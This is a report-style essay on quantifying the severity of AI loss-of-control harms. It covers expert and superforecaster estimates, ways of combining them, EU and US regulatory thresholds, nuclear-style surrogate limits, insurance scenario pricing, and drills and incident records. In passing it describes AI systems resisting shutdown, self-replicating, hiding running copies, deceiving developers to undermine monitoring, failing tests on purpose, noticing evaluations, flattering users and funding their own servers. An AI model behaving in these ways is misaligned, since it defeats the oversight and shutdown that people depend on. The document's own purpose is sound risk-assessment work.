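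| Group | AI catastrophe by 2050 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2050 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts (about 30) | 5% | 12% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. This gap is easy to miss. Saeri and colleagues, for example, write that the tournament gave "roughly a 3% chance", which is the experts' figure alone.

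Dividing each group's probability of extinction by its probability of catastrophe shows roughly how likely the group thinks a catastrophe is to end in extinction. For 2100, the ratio is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, so most of their disagreement seems to be about whether a catastrophe will happen. For 2050, however, the ratios are 22% and 4%. The ratios use median forecasts, and the median for extinction may come from a different person than the median for catastrophe. The forecasts also include disasters caused by human misuse of AI.

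The medians were still far apart at the end of the tournament, despite discussion, so the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023 to find out why. The follow-up, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The two groups still disagreed strongly about the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

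The superforecasters are no longer the more optimistic group when the harms are smaller. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports results from its expert panel in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

The panel's experts also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people:

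| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Dividing the 1–5% for 2050 by the 62% for a smaller event suggests that experts expect between 2% and 8% of the futures with a major AI harm to include a global catastrophe. The calculation is crude because the 62% isn't conditional on either speed of progress. It is still closer to a severity estimate than most published figures, and it suggests that these experts think a major AI accident would usually be far less severe than a global catastrophe.

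### Combining five answers

Suppose an estimator asks five experts for q itself and they answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The estimator could combine the answers by taking their arithmetic mean, their median, or the geometric mean of their odds. A probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.25. Multiplying the five odds and taking the fifth root gives about 0.042, which converts back to a probability of 4.0%.

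| Rule | Combined q | If the lowest answer were 0.0001% | If the highest answer were 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 15.2% | 15.2% | 24.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 1.0% | 7.1% |

If the worst outcome is valued at $550 trillion, the expected harm is about $84 trillion using the arithmetic mean, $28 trillion using the median, and $22 trillion using the odds.

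The arithmetic mean is right if exactly one expert has the correct theory and each is equally likely to be that expert. It also gives the average of the five expected harms. But it depends mostly on the highest answers. The expert who said 50% contributes 10 of the 15.2 percentage points, while changing a low answer from 1% to one in a million barely changes the mean.

The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to very low answers too, so a single overconfident sceptic can pull it down. But it handles new evidence consistently. If a test result doubles every expert's odds, the combined odds also double, whether the estimator combines the answers before or after the experts update. The arithmetic mean is inconsistent, giving 26.4% if the estimator combines first and 22.3% if the experts update first.

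The median protects against a typing error or an expert who exaggerates to influence the result, but it ignores how extreme the other answers are. That is a serious loss when the extreme answers account for most of the expected harm.

The arithmetic mean seems best for estimating expected harm when experts disagree because they hold rival theories, which seems to be why they disagree about whether an AI would spare people. Averaging the odds works better when experts share a theory but have different evidence. Publishing all five answers lets readers apply whichever rule they prefer.

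It's also important to ask for q directly, because dividing averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose one expert gives 50% for both P(L) and q, and another gives 2% for both. Their products are 25% and 0.04%, which average 12.5%. Dividing this by their average P(L) of 26% gives a q of 48%, but their answers for q average 26%.

### Why nobody can score forecasts of extinction

Forecasters of extinction can't build a track record the way weather forecasters can. If extinction happens, nobody is left to check the forecasts, so any record that anyone sees will favour low numbers. Survival until 2100 would also barely distinguish the two groups in the tournament. The experts put the chance of surviving AI at 97% and the superforecasters put it at 99.6%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03. A forecast of q is even harder to check, because we can test it only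 if a loss of control happens first.

The tournament used a partial substitute called reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. This encourages effort, but forecasters who all make the same mistake still score well.

Answers to questions about other people's opinions can also be misread. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average answer was 23%, and its report presented this as a probability of rapid progress. The two are different, because an expert could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and also certain that those panellists will be wrong. The Institute corrected the wording after criticism, according to its *Introducing LEAP*.

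Forecasts about AI capabilities are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports predictions of the longest software task that any model will complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began in April. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers gave AI at least a 50% chance of building a payment processing site from scratch by 2028.

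Researchers' forecasts so far suggest that they tend to underestimate how quickly AI will progress. According to Portfolio, their median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one. The respondents were different each time, and nobody knows the true date yet, but a well-informed group's forecasts should not keep moving in the same direction.

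This affects the overall probability of disaster more than it affects q. Suppose a forecaster uses the panel's figures for 2100 and gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80%. The chance of a catastrophe is then 3.6%. If the forecaster has underestimated progress and the two chances should be swapped, it rises to 8.4%. The correction doesn't show whether an AI in control would spare people, and an expert could be wrong about that even after predicting every benchmark score correctly.

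A better test of judgement about severity would use smaller events. Experts could forecast what share of the next 50 break-ins by AI agents will cost more than $1 million, or last more than a week. A forecast of 2% means one such case and a forecast of 20% means ten, so we would soon learn which was closer. An expert who did badly would deserve less trust about q, but a good score would be weaker evidence, because the worst outcomes may have different causes.

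## Stating the result for a decision

An estimator who has reviewed the models, tests, incidents and expert opinions will have fairly good figures for small losses of control but a very wide range for q, the probability of the worst outcome class. Companies and governments must still decide whether to go ahead with an AI system. How much the estimate helps them depends on how the estimator states it, and the current rules allow very loose statements.

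### What the EU's Code asks for

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for companies to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm for each systemic risk, including loss of control. The estimates may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", so companies can use words instead of numbers. One of the Code's examples is a score such as "moderate" or "critical". AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the Code as requiring an estimate that "quantifies" probability and severity, but the Code's text is less strict.

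Touzet and colleagues point out that precise numbers aren't always feasible, which is a reason to allow words. But one reader may take "critical" to mean $2 billion of damage and another to mean extinction. A company can prevent this by attaching a range to each word. Another example in the Code similarly uses a grid that combines a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

The Code doesn't set an acceptable level of harm, so each company writes and justifies its own criteria. For loss of control, the criteria must include tiers defined by what a model can do, at least one of which the model hasn't reached. A company may add risk estimates to the tiers but doesn't have to. It could therefore estimate severity in one part of its report and base its decision mostly on capability tests. It must still take the estimate into account and leave a safety margin in case tests are flawed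 or safeguards fail.

Before putting a model on the market, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report with its estimates and its assumptions about how people will use the model. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. The list is useful for severity estimates because they can quickly go out of date.

### Lines at 50 people and $1 billion

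Three US states define catastrophic harm in numbers. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to one of two results in a single incident:

- death or serious injury for more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion of damage to property

The incident must also involve certain behaviour by the model, such as evading the control of its developer or user. The New York State Senate's amended bill, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same two lines, and so does Illinois' SB 315, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports.

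The threshold number of people was a political choice. New York's original law set it at 100 or more, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a bill, apparently an earlier draft of SB 53, with a threshold of more than 100.

Companies can choose different cutoffs. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An incident that destroyed $10 billion of property and hurt nobody would be above California's cutoff but below OpenAI's. OpenAI's thresholds for individual models describe abilities instead of amounts of harm. One threshold is whether a model can give meaningful help to novices who want to create known biological or chemical threats.

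A cut-off turns severity into a yes-or-no question. A $1.1 billion accident and human extinction both count as catastrophic in all three states, although extinction would kill 160 million times the legal threshold for deaths. If a company reports that 5% of losses of control would be catastrophic in the legal sense, q could be anything from zero to 5%.

This is a sensible way to decide which risks a company has to assess and report, because the test is fairly easy to apply and doesn't require people to agree on the value of a life. It is much less suitable for deciding how much protection a risk deserves. But the laws allow companies to use several tiers in their own safety frameworks, so a company could add a separate tier for extinction.

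The cut-offs also miss some large harms. Because the harm must come from a single incident, a gradual loss of human influence may never count. Most of the cost of a three-month blackout is lost output, which is arguably not property damage, though the blackout could still qualify because of the deaths it caused.

### What nuclear regulators limit instead of deaths

Regulators can also set a limit on something easier to estimate than the harm. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of death that people living nearby already face from other accidents and from cancer. These goals are hard to check for a particular plant because the number of deaths from a nuclear accident depends on the wind, the evacuation and how many people live in the area.

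The regulator therefore uses a benchmark for core damage of less than about once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A country with 100 reactors exactly at this benchmark would expect one damaged core per century. The frequency of core damage is a *surrogate measure*, a measurable quantity that regulators limit in place of the harm itself. Engineers can calculate it from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, without predicting how many people would die.

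The surrogate does not measure severity. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both destroyed much of a reactor core, but the containment building at Three Mile Island kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. US regulators also use a second benchmark, ten times stricter, for accidents that quickly release a large amount of radioactive material.

For loss of control, the equivalent might be how often an AI system keeps running for more than 24 hours after its developer tries to stop it. Suppose a regulator limited this to once in 10,000 years of deployment. If every route to extinction included such an event, extinction could not happen more often than that, even if q were 100%. The regulator could set and enforce the limit without knowing q.

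California's law already includes a trigger of this kind. Outside tests designed to produce such behaviour, developers have to report a model that deceives them to undermine their monitoring when the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody gets hurt. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymised summary of reported incidents every year, which could help show how often they happen, but the law sets no limit on their number.

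A surrogate for loss of control would be weaker than the nuclear one in several ways:

- A reactor holds a similar amount of fuel from one year to the next, while each new AI model may be able to do more damage after an escape. The same limit would then allow more harm every year.
- In a passive loss of control, nobody tries to stop the system, so the measure would stay at zero while people became unable to take their decisions back.
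- A damaged core can't hide, but a capable AI system might conceal that some of its copies are still running.

Showing that a company meets the limit would also be hard. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 agent-years of deployment with no events. A company running a million agents would accumulate that in 11 days. But its agents all run on the same model and face the same 11 days of conditions, so they are far from a million independent tests.

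### Deciding without a full distribution

Some decision rules need less information than a complete severity distribution. To compare them, suppose a company wants to use 2,000 copies of an AI agent to maintain software at 300 hospitals for a year, and expects this to prevent 200 deaths. It puts the chance of a loss of control at 1%, and q, here the probability of extinction, between 0.001% and 0.5%. The chance of extinction during the year is then between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 20,000. (All these numbers are invented.)

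A regulator could cap the probability of the worst class of outcome, for example by requiring the chance of extinction to stay below one in a million per year. The top of the hospital project's range is 50 times this limit, so the company would have to make a loss of control less likely or find evidence for a lower q. The rule doesn't require putting a value on the loss from extinction, so it avoids the problem of unbounded expected losses. Touzet and colleagues outline a similar system, in which developers model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Their proposal leaves the level of the limits to policymakers.

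The usual objection is that nobody can verify such a small probability, so the cap favours companies that make confident assumptions. Supporters can reply that a cap only requires a credible upper bound, which the regulator can make the company prove. If the company can't rule out 0.5%, the regulator uses 0.5%. That is a good answer as long as the regulator is willing to reject weak arguments. The cap also has to cover all projects together, because 1,000 projects that each carry a one-in-a-million annual risk carry a combined annual risk of about 1 in 1,000.

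**Worst-case rules.** Under a worst-case rule, the company chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The rule needs no probabilities. If the worst result of waiting is 200 deaths and the worst result of going ahead is extinction, the company would wait.

One rule is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. Critics object that people can invent a story that ends in extinction for almost any option. Waiting, for example, might let a less careful company take the lead. Waiting and going ahead then have the same worst case, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either. Defenders can limit the rule to credible outcomes, but deciding which outcomes are credible requires estimating their probability, which the rule was meant to avoid.

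Engineers avoid some of this difficulty by ruling out specific failures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a safety goal that no single failure should cause loss of life. Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. They want the same approach for AI, but acknowledge that current models are too opaque for strong guarantees.

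**Precaution.** The Code's preamble recognises the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment. In its weak form, the principle means that a lack of proof doesn't justify failing to take protective measures. In its strong form, it requires the company to show that the system is safe before using it.

The standard objection to precaution is that it can count against every option, since 200 patients would die if the company waited. The reply is that the company can end a delay whenever it likes, or start with ten hospitals, but nobody can reverse an extinction. This reply is strongest when waiting will produce better evidence. If the company will know no more about q next year, it will face the same choice again after 200 avoidable deaths.

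A company that prefers to weigh costs against benefits can calculate a break-even point. If it values each of the 200 lives at $10 million, waiting costs $2 billion. With extinction priced at $550 trillion, the two sides balance when

0.01 × q × $550 trillion = $2 billion, so q ≈ 0.036%

The company's range for q includes values on both sides of this, so it should look for evidence that q is above or below 0.036%. But $550 trillion is only about $69,000 for each person alive. The calculation therefore values a hospital patient's life at about 145 times the life of someone who dies in an extinction. At $10 million per life on both sides, extinction costs $80,000 trillion and the break-even q falls to 0.00025%. The whole range is above that, so the company should wait. (This assumes that waiting removes the year's risk and that no other company takes the same risk instead.)

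### A good statement and a bad one

A good statement of severity for the hospital project might look like this:

The figures cover 2,000 copies of version 3 of the agent in 300 hospitals over 12 months. Loss of control means at least one copy runs for more than an hour after staff have tried to stop it. The figures assume this has happened and exclude any gradual loss of human influence over hospitals.

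| Outcome class | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Contained: less than $10 million, no deaths | 90% (range 76–97%) | 36 of 40 similar incidents |
| Serious: worse than contained, up to $1 billion and 50 deaths | 9% (3–24%) | The other four incidents, adjusted to leave room for worse classes |
| Catastrophic: worse than serious, short of extinction | About 1% (0.1–5%) | A model of hospital outages, checked by outside engineers |
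| Extinction (q) | 0.001–0.5% | Lowest and highest answers from five outside experts |

The median harm is $400,000. The 95th percentile is about $100 million, so one case in 20 would be worse than that.

*Average.* None given. With extinction priced at $550 trillion, the last row alone would add between $5.5 billion and $2.75 trillion, depending on q.

The experts relied on a test in which the agent failed to keep itself running for a day without help. If a later version passes the test, the company will withdraw the range for q. It will also redo the estimate if the agents gain access to medical devices, if the number of copies exceeds 5,000, or if a drill shows that staff need more than a day to shut every copy down.

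Readers who disagree with part of this can replace that part and keep the rest. Someone who thinks the experts were too optimistic can use a higher q without changing the figures for ordinary incidents. The EU's Code would also require the company to compare the risk when its safeguards are in place to the risk from the model when testers have drawn out its full abilities.

A bad statement could use exactly the same evidence:

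> The expected harm from loss of control is $1.378 trillion. However, a catastrophic outcome is very unlikely, since none of 40 incidents was catastrophic. Overall severity is moderate.

| Wording | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "expected harm from loss of control" | Readers can't tell whether this assumes that control has been lost. If it does, the expected harm for the year is only 1% as large, or about $14 billion. |
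| "$1.378 trillion" | The four digits hide a 500-fold range. The figure comes from averaging the lowest and highest values of q and multiplying by a price for extinction that the company doesn't mention. |
| "catastrophic" | This could mean $1.1 billion of damage or the end of humanity. |
| "very unlikely" | This could mean 0.5% or 0.001%, and the regulator's decision might depend on which. |
| "none of 40 incidents" | Even if 7% of cases ended in catastrophe, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 40. |
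| "moderate" | One word covers both a typical loss of $400,000 and extinction. |

The bad statement also has no stated scope or conditions for withdrawal, so someone could still quote it after the company doubles the number of agents and gives them a more capable model.

California, New York and Illinois prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The company might be able to defend the bad statement under that exception, because each part has some basis in the evidence. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to have their compliance independently audited every year, which neither California nor New York does. An auditor could check the good statement by counting the 40 incidents, reading the experts' answers and repeating the shutdown drill, but would have no similar way to check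 the word "moderate".

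## What a quantitative science of these harms would need

The range for q is the weakest entry in the hospital company's statement, because nobody can check five experts' answers about extinction. Nuclear engineers had a similar problem in the 1970s, when they tried to estimate the risk of accidents that had never happened at a commercial reactor. Their early estimates were poor, and regulators came to rely on such estimates widely only about 15 years later, after a serious accident.

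### How nuclear engineers began

Until the 1970s US regulators worked mainly from a list of accidents that every plant had to withstand, such as a sudden break in its largest cooling pipe. They didn't calculate how likely each accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, usually known by its report number, WASH-1400, did. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the team, which studied two American plants roughly as follows:

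1. Choose something that could start an accident, such as a leaking pipe.
2. Draw an event tree, which branches at each safety system depending on whether the system works.
3. Draw a fault tree for each safety system, working backwards from its failure to the pumps, valves, power supplies and human errors that could cause it.
4. Use the failure rates of those parts to calculate the probability of each path through the event tree.
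5. Estimate how much radioactive material each path would release, and how many people that would kill in different weather.

The team estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The executive summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with other hazards, and rated an accident with many deaths about as likely as a deadly meteorite strike.

Critics attacked both the comparison and the calculation, particularly its treatment of human error and of failures that disable several safety systems at once. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group praised the method but couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and it considered the error ranges "greatly understated". In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it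 did not consider the overall risk estimate reliable, though it did not reject the method.

About ten weeks later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. WASH-1400 hadn't covered that plant's design, but it had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that worried regulators most. The study had been useful for ranking the causes of accidents even though its estimate of the total risk was in doubt.

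The accident was also weak evidence against the estimated total rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. US commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then, so at that rate there would have been only a 2.5% chance of a melted core.

Official investigations of the accident recommended wider use of the method. In 1988 the Commission asked every US plant to look for its own weaknesses, and most used the method to do so. In 1990 it published new studies of five plants that treated uncertainty more explicitly.

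### Why the reactor estimates could improve

Reactor designs stay in use for decades, so an analysis from one year still applies the next. Reactor parts also fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates. If a type of pump fails once in 1,000 starts, and the industry starts such pumps 5,000 times a year, engineers will see about five failures a year. They can use these failures to correct a wrong estimate of the rate quickly, without having to observe a core melt.

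Regulators could also make plants report what went wrong. The Commission began to study these reports for *precursors*, events that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong. For each one, analysts put the actual failures into the plant's event tree and calculate the chance that core damage would have followed. Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for an incident with an AI agent.

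Most of these conditions are absent for AI. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that modern AI models are hard to divide into parts with known failure rates. Developers change the models often, and a capable system might fail in ways its designers never considered. They compare the task to modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation", in which case an event tree could be out of date before it was finished.

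### Scenarios from one team and prices from another

With no record of catastrophes to learn from, Carpenter and colleagues propose making up the missing events systematically, in a process they call dark speculation. They sort catastrophes into observed events, imagined events that haven't happened yet, and unimagined events, which they describe as known to God alone. Someone who relies on the record counts only the observed ones and will tend to assume that the worst disaster so far is the worst possible. The aim is to turn unimagined events into imagined ones before they happen. Each round works like this:

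1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a charity or a government body, writes one detailed scenario. It specifies the people and AI systems involved, what each of them does, and in what order.
2. Underwriters, whose job is to assess and price risks for insurers, estimate how likely the scenario is over a given period and how much it would cost. They work separately from the writers.
3. Meanwhile the underwriters update their estimates for events that have really happened.
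4. The agency adds up the expected losses from observed and imagined events.
5. It publishes the scenario with the estimates, then starts on a new one.

The calculation in step 4 uses insurers' compound loss model. If λ is the number of events per year and ξ is the average loss per event, then

expected loss per year = λ(observed) × ξ(observed) + λ(imagined) × ξ(imagined)

When there are several kinds of event, each adds its own λ × ξ. Here is an example with invented numbers:

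| Event | Status | Events per year | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes a company's data | Observed | 4 | $2 million | $8 million |
| Agent shuts down a payment network for two days | Imagined | 1 in 100 | $500 million | $5 million |
| Copies of an agent spread through hospital networks | Imagined | 1 in 2,000 | $40 billion | $20 million |
| **Total** | | **about 4.01** | | **$33 million** |

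Someone who used only the record would estimate $8 million. Carpenter and colleagues recognize that people without a formal process still imagine some disasters. If such a person counted a fifth of the imagined risk, the estimate would be $13 million, which is still $20 million too low if the underwriters are right.

The table also gives an average severity of about $8.2 million per event ($33 million divided by 4.01 events), compared with $2 million from the record alone. About 1 event in 8,000 is a hospital disaster, and that fraction would be q if hospital disasters were the worst class. But it comes almost entirely from the underwriters' guess of 1 in 2,000, so the process has shifted the problem of estimating q to them.

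Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate likelihood as well as losses. The precedent from terrorism insurance doesn't help with likelihood. In the Atlanta car bomb exercise, insurers had to estimate only their losses, and they could look up which buildings they insured in the affected area.

### Whether repetition improves the prices

Repeating the process adds scenarios, which can make the list of dangers more complete and show where someone could intervene. If the hospital scenario depends on one shared password system, hospitals can fix that system without knowing whether the probability of the disaster was 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 200,000.

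Whether repetition makes the prices more accurate is much less clear. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that imagined losses have "no reality check". Their model deals with this by assuming that the underwriters' errors average zero and are unrelated to the size of the true loss. Under that assumption, if the true cost of the hospital disaster were $40 billion and each of 100 underwriters were typically off by $20 billion in a random direction, their average would typically be off by only $2 billion.

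But suppose every underwriter assumes that hospitals would recover in one week, when they would really take two, and this error halves all the estimates. The average then settles near $20 billion, and asking more underwriters only makes people more confident in the wrong number. Nothing that happens in later rounds would correct it. In nuclear safety, counts of failed pumps did correct at least part of the calculation.

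Separating writers from underwriters has a different purpose, which is to keep a story's vividness from raising its estimated probability. Carpenter and colleagues show that this works if underwriters' errors about likelihood get smaller as the disasters get larger. They offer no data for that condition, and the opposite seems more plausible, since underwriters have the most experience with ordinary losses.

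The model also assumes that the average loss is finite and that disasters arrive independently, two simplifications that matter for loss of control. Carpenter and colleagues note that real disasters may instead cluster after somebody discovers a new weakness. They also point out that a misaligned AI system could avoid the scenarios people have prepared for and choose one they haven't imagined. Keeping some scenarios secret might help, but then outsiders couldn't check them.

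Repeating the exercise would be more useful if the agency included scenarios likely enough to occur within a year, such as an agent gaining administrator access at another company, and compared the prices with the results. This would show which underwriters tend to guess too low. It wouldn't show whether they were right about the hospital disaster, but it would provide some feedback, which the current proposal doesn't.

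### What insurers do about AI losses

Insurers have a more direct reason to price AI risk correctly, because they lose money if they charge too little. Some are avoiding the problem. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI losses from general liability policies. Others sell cover for AI. Munich Re, for example, insures companies against AI systems that perform worse than promised.

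Policies of this kind produce claims, which are good evidence of what small failures cost. Exclusions produce no claims, so the more insurers exclude, the less anyone learns. This lack of data can last a long time, as it has in cyber insurance. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found few papers measuring the severity of cyber losses and described insurers as correcting their models with claims data as they go.

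Terrorism insurance went through a similar period after the attacks of September 2001, when many US insurers stopped covering terrorism. In 2002 Congress set up a programme in which the government shares the losses, and the Atlanta exercise exists because of it. A similar arrangement for AI could require insurers to estimate losses they would otherwise exclude. But the terrorism programme covers at most $100 billion of insured losses a year, and the price Stix and colleagues put on extinction is about 5,500 times that. No insurer will ever pay a claim for extinction, so the market can't be expected to price it.

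### Shared classes and a model of the aftermath

Researchers need shared outcome classes and units to combine evidence from different groups. Several sets exist, including the three classes from Stix and colleagues, the five levels in the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues, and the legal thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. None can be neatly converted into another. Ziosi and colleagues found little research on how to measure the risks of advanced AI, and some published scores came with little or no explanation of how they were derived.

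Wisakanto and colleagues offer a format that others could adopt, in which assessors choose bands instead of exact numbers. The top of each band is perhaps ten times the bottom, and standard tables give examples of the harm that belongs in each. If the probability of an outcome is between 0.1% and 1% and its cost is between $10 billion and $100 billion, the expected loss is between $10 million and $1 billion. A single estimate of $100 million would hide that hundredfold range. Agreeing on a set of bands would require a body that many developers and researchers were willing to follow, but no new science.

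Researchers also need models of what happens after a loss of control. Nuclear engineers divide their analysis into three levels: the chance of core damage, the release of radioactive material, and the harm to people outside the plant. Most quantitative work on AI, including SaferAI's ransomware model, is most detailed at the equivalent of the first level, but a severity estimate needs the other two.

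Parts of such a model could come from other fields. A hospital that loses its records for three days has much the same problem whether the cause was an AI system, a criminal or a flood, so researchers can use studies of past outages to estimate the harm. Those studies are less helpful when many hospitals fail at once and can't send patients to each other, or when the system responsible keeps interfering with repairs. Wisakanto and colleagues' framework includes a way to describe how harm spreads and grows as it passes through society, but it covers each path in less detail so that it can include more of them.

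### Drills and incident records

To model the aftermath, researchers need to know how long people take to notice a problem, stop the system and repair the damage. The incidents of 2026 provide a few such times, all from cases that somebody happened to find. Drills could provide many more. US nuclear plants have to hold a full emergency exercise every two years, but AI companies have no comparable duty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that audits of how safely AI organisations operate are still uncommon.

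Companies would have to publish the time taken in every drill, because an average can be badly misleading. Suppose a company takes 6 hours to find and stop the test program in 18 of its 20 drills, and 72 hours in the other two. The average is 12.6 hours. Now suppose a real system starts as one copy and doubles every 6 hours. There would be about four copies after 12.6 hours, but there would be two after 6 hours and 4,096 after 72. Averaged across the 20 drill times, that is about 411 copies, almost all of them from the two slow drills.

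For real incidents, Ziosi and colleagues describe two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents Monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Reporting to them is voluntary, and the collections aren't designed to work together. A record that helped with severity would contain at least:

- the times when the behaviour began, when somebody noticed, when it stopped, and when repairs were complete
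- deaths, injuries and costs, with "unknown" kept separate from zero
- the model's version, its permissions and the number of copies running
- which safeguards failed, which one finally worked, and whether it worked by luck
- how many similar runs took place without an incident

The last item is often the hardest to get because companies publish little about how people use their models. Without it, ten incidents in a year could mean that agents are dangerous or that very many are in use.

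Casper and Mindermann argue that even competitors have an interest in sharing incident reports, just as aircraft manufacturers share accident data. Their argument is plausible for accidents that frighten customers away from the whole industry. It is weaker when a report would expose one company to lawsuits, so a purely voluntary system would probably miss some of the most informative cases.

Incident records also capture sudden losses of control better than gradual ones. Casper and Mindermann describe a study which found that posts about emotional dependence on a ChatGPT discussion forum rose sharply nearly six months before journalists reported the problem, although no single post was an incident. Researchers could similarly track people's dependence on AI at work, for example by counting how many banks could still process loans by hand.

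### Tests and forecasts for each link

Model tests would be more useful if each test corresponded to a link in a causal model. Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on how to put test results into a risk model, and they list how to combine tests, usage data and incident reports as an open problem. Researchers have begun to test component abilities such as self-replication and resistance to shutdown. Casper and Mindermann treat the results as early evidence about those components, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

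Suppose an estimator is assessing the link "the system keeps running for a week after its developer cancels its accounts" and thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could do this. To interpret a test of this ability, the estimator needs to know how often a model with the ability would pass and how often a model without it would pass. If these rates are 90% and 10%, a pass raises the estimate from 20% to 69%, and a failure lowers it to 2.7%.

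If a capable model would pass only half the time because it might fail on purpose, a failure lowers the 20% probability to just 12%. Casper and Mindermann describe a real case. When Apollo Research tested a Claude 4.6 model, the model said so often that it was in a test that Apollo concluded its results couldn't provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment. Developers usually publish a model's score, but not how often a capable or incapable model would get that score. Without those figures, nobody can calculate how much the score should change the probability.

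Casper and Mindermann also warn that the worst behaviour found in a test is only a lower limit on the worst a model could do. In April 2025 OpenAI's tests did not detect that a version of GPT-4o flattered its users to the point of endorsing harmful behaviour.

Forecasts of intermediate events could fill some of the gaps between tests. Casper and Mindermann report that some existing agents already earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, so a forecaster could estimate the probability that, by the end of 2027, an agent will pay for its own servers for three months without its developer's help. The score could be the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A 40% forecast would score 0.36 if the event happened and 0.16 if it didn't, while a 5% forecast would score 0.90 or 0.0025. One question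 is little evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, but after 50 or 100 it would be fairly clear whose numbers to use for steps that nobody has tested. Existing forecasting panels mostly ask about AI's capabilities and about final disasters, and much less about the steps in between.

### What research may not settle

Some of the uncertainty in a severity estimate exists only because nobody has taken the measurements. Drills can narrow the range for shutdown times, and studies of outages can do the same for costs. Other uncertainty comes from systems that don't exist yet. Nobody can test whether a future AI system would spare people once it was in control, and tests of today's models may be a poor guide if developers build later ones differently. Severity also depends on how much access people give these systems, which researchers can't measure in advance because people haven't decided yet.

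An invented example shows how far measurement could get. Suppose that q is the product of two numbers:

q = P(people fail to contain the system) × P(extinction | they fail)

Before any research, the first number is somewhere between 1% and 50%, and the second is between 0.01% and 25%. Their product, q, then ranges from 0.0001% to 12.5%, a factor of 125,000. If a few years of drills narrow the first number to between 5% and 10%, q ranges from 0.0005% to 2.5%, a factor of 5,000. That range is 25 times narrower, but q is still uncertain by more than three orders of magnitude because the drills don't narrow the range for the second number.

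Some uncertainty that research cannot reduce today will become reducible once a new system exists and researchers can test it. But they need time to test it before people depend on it. Casper and Mindermann describe assessing the risk of loss of control as more a matter of prediction than an empirical science, and that will remain true as long as the systems that matter most are the ones that have not been built yet.

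### Whether to publish numbers now

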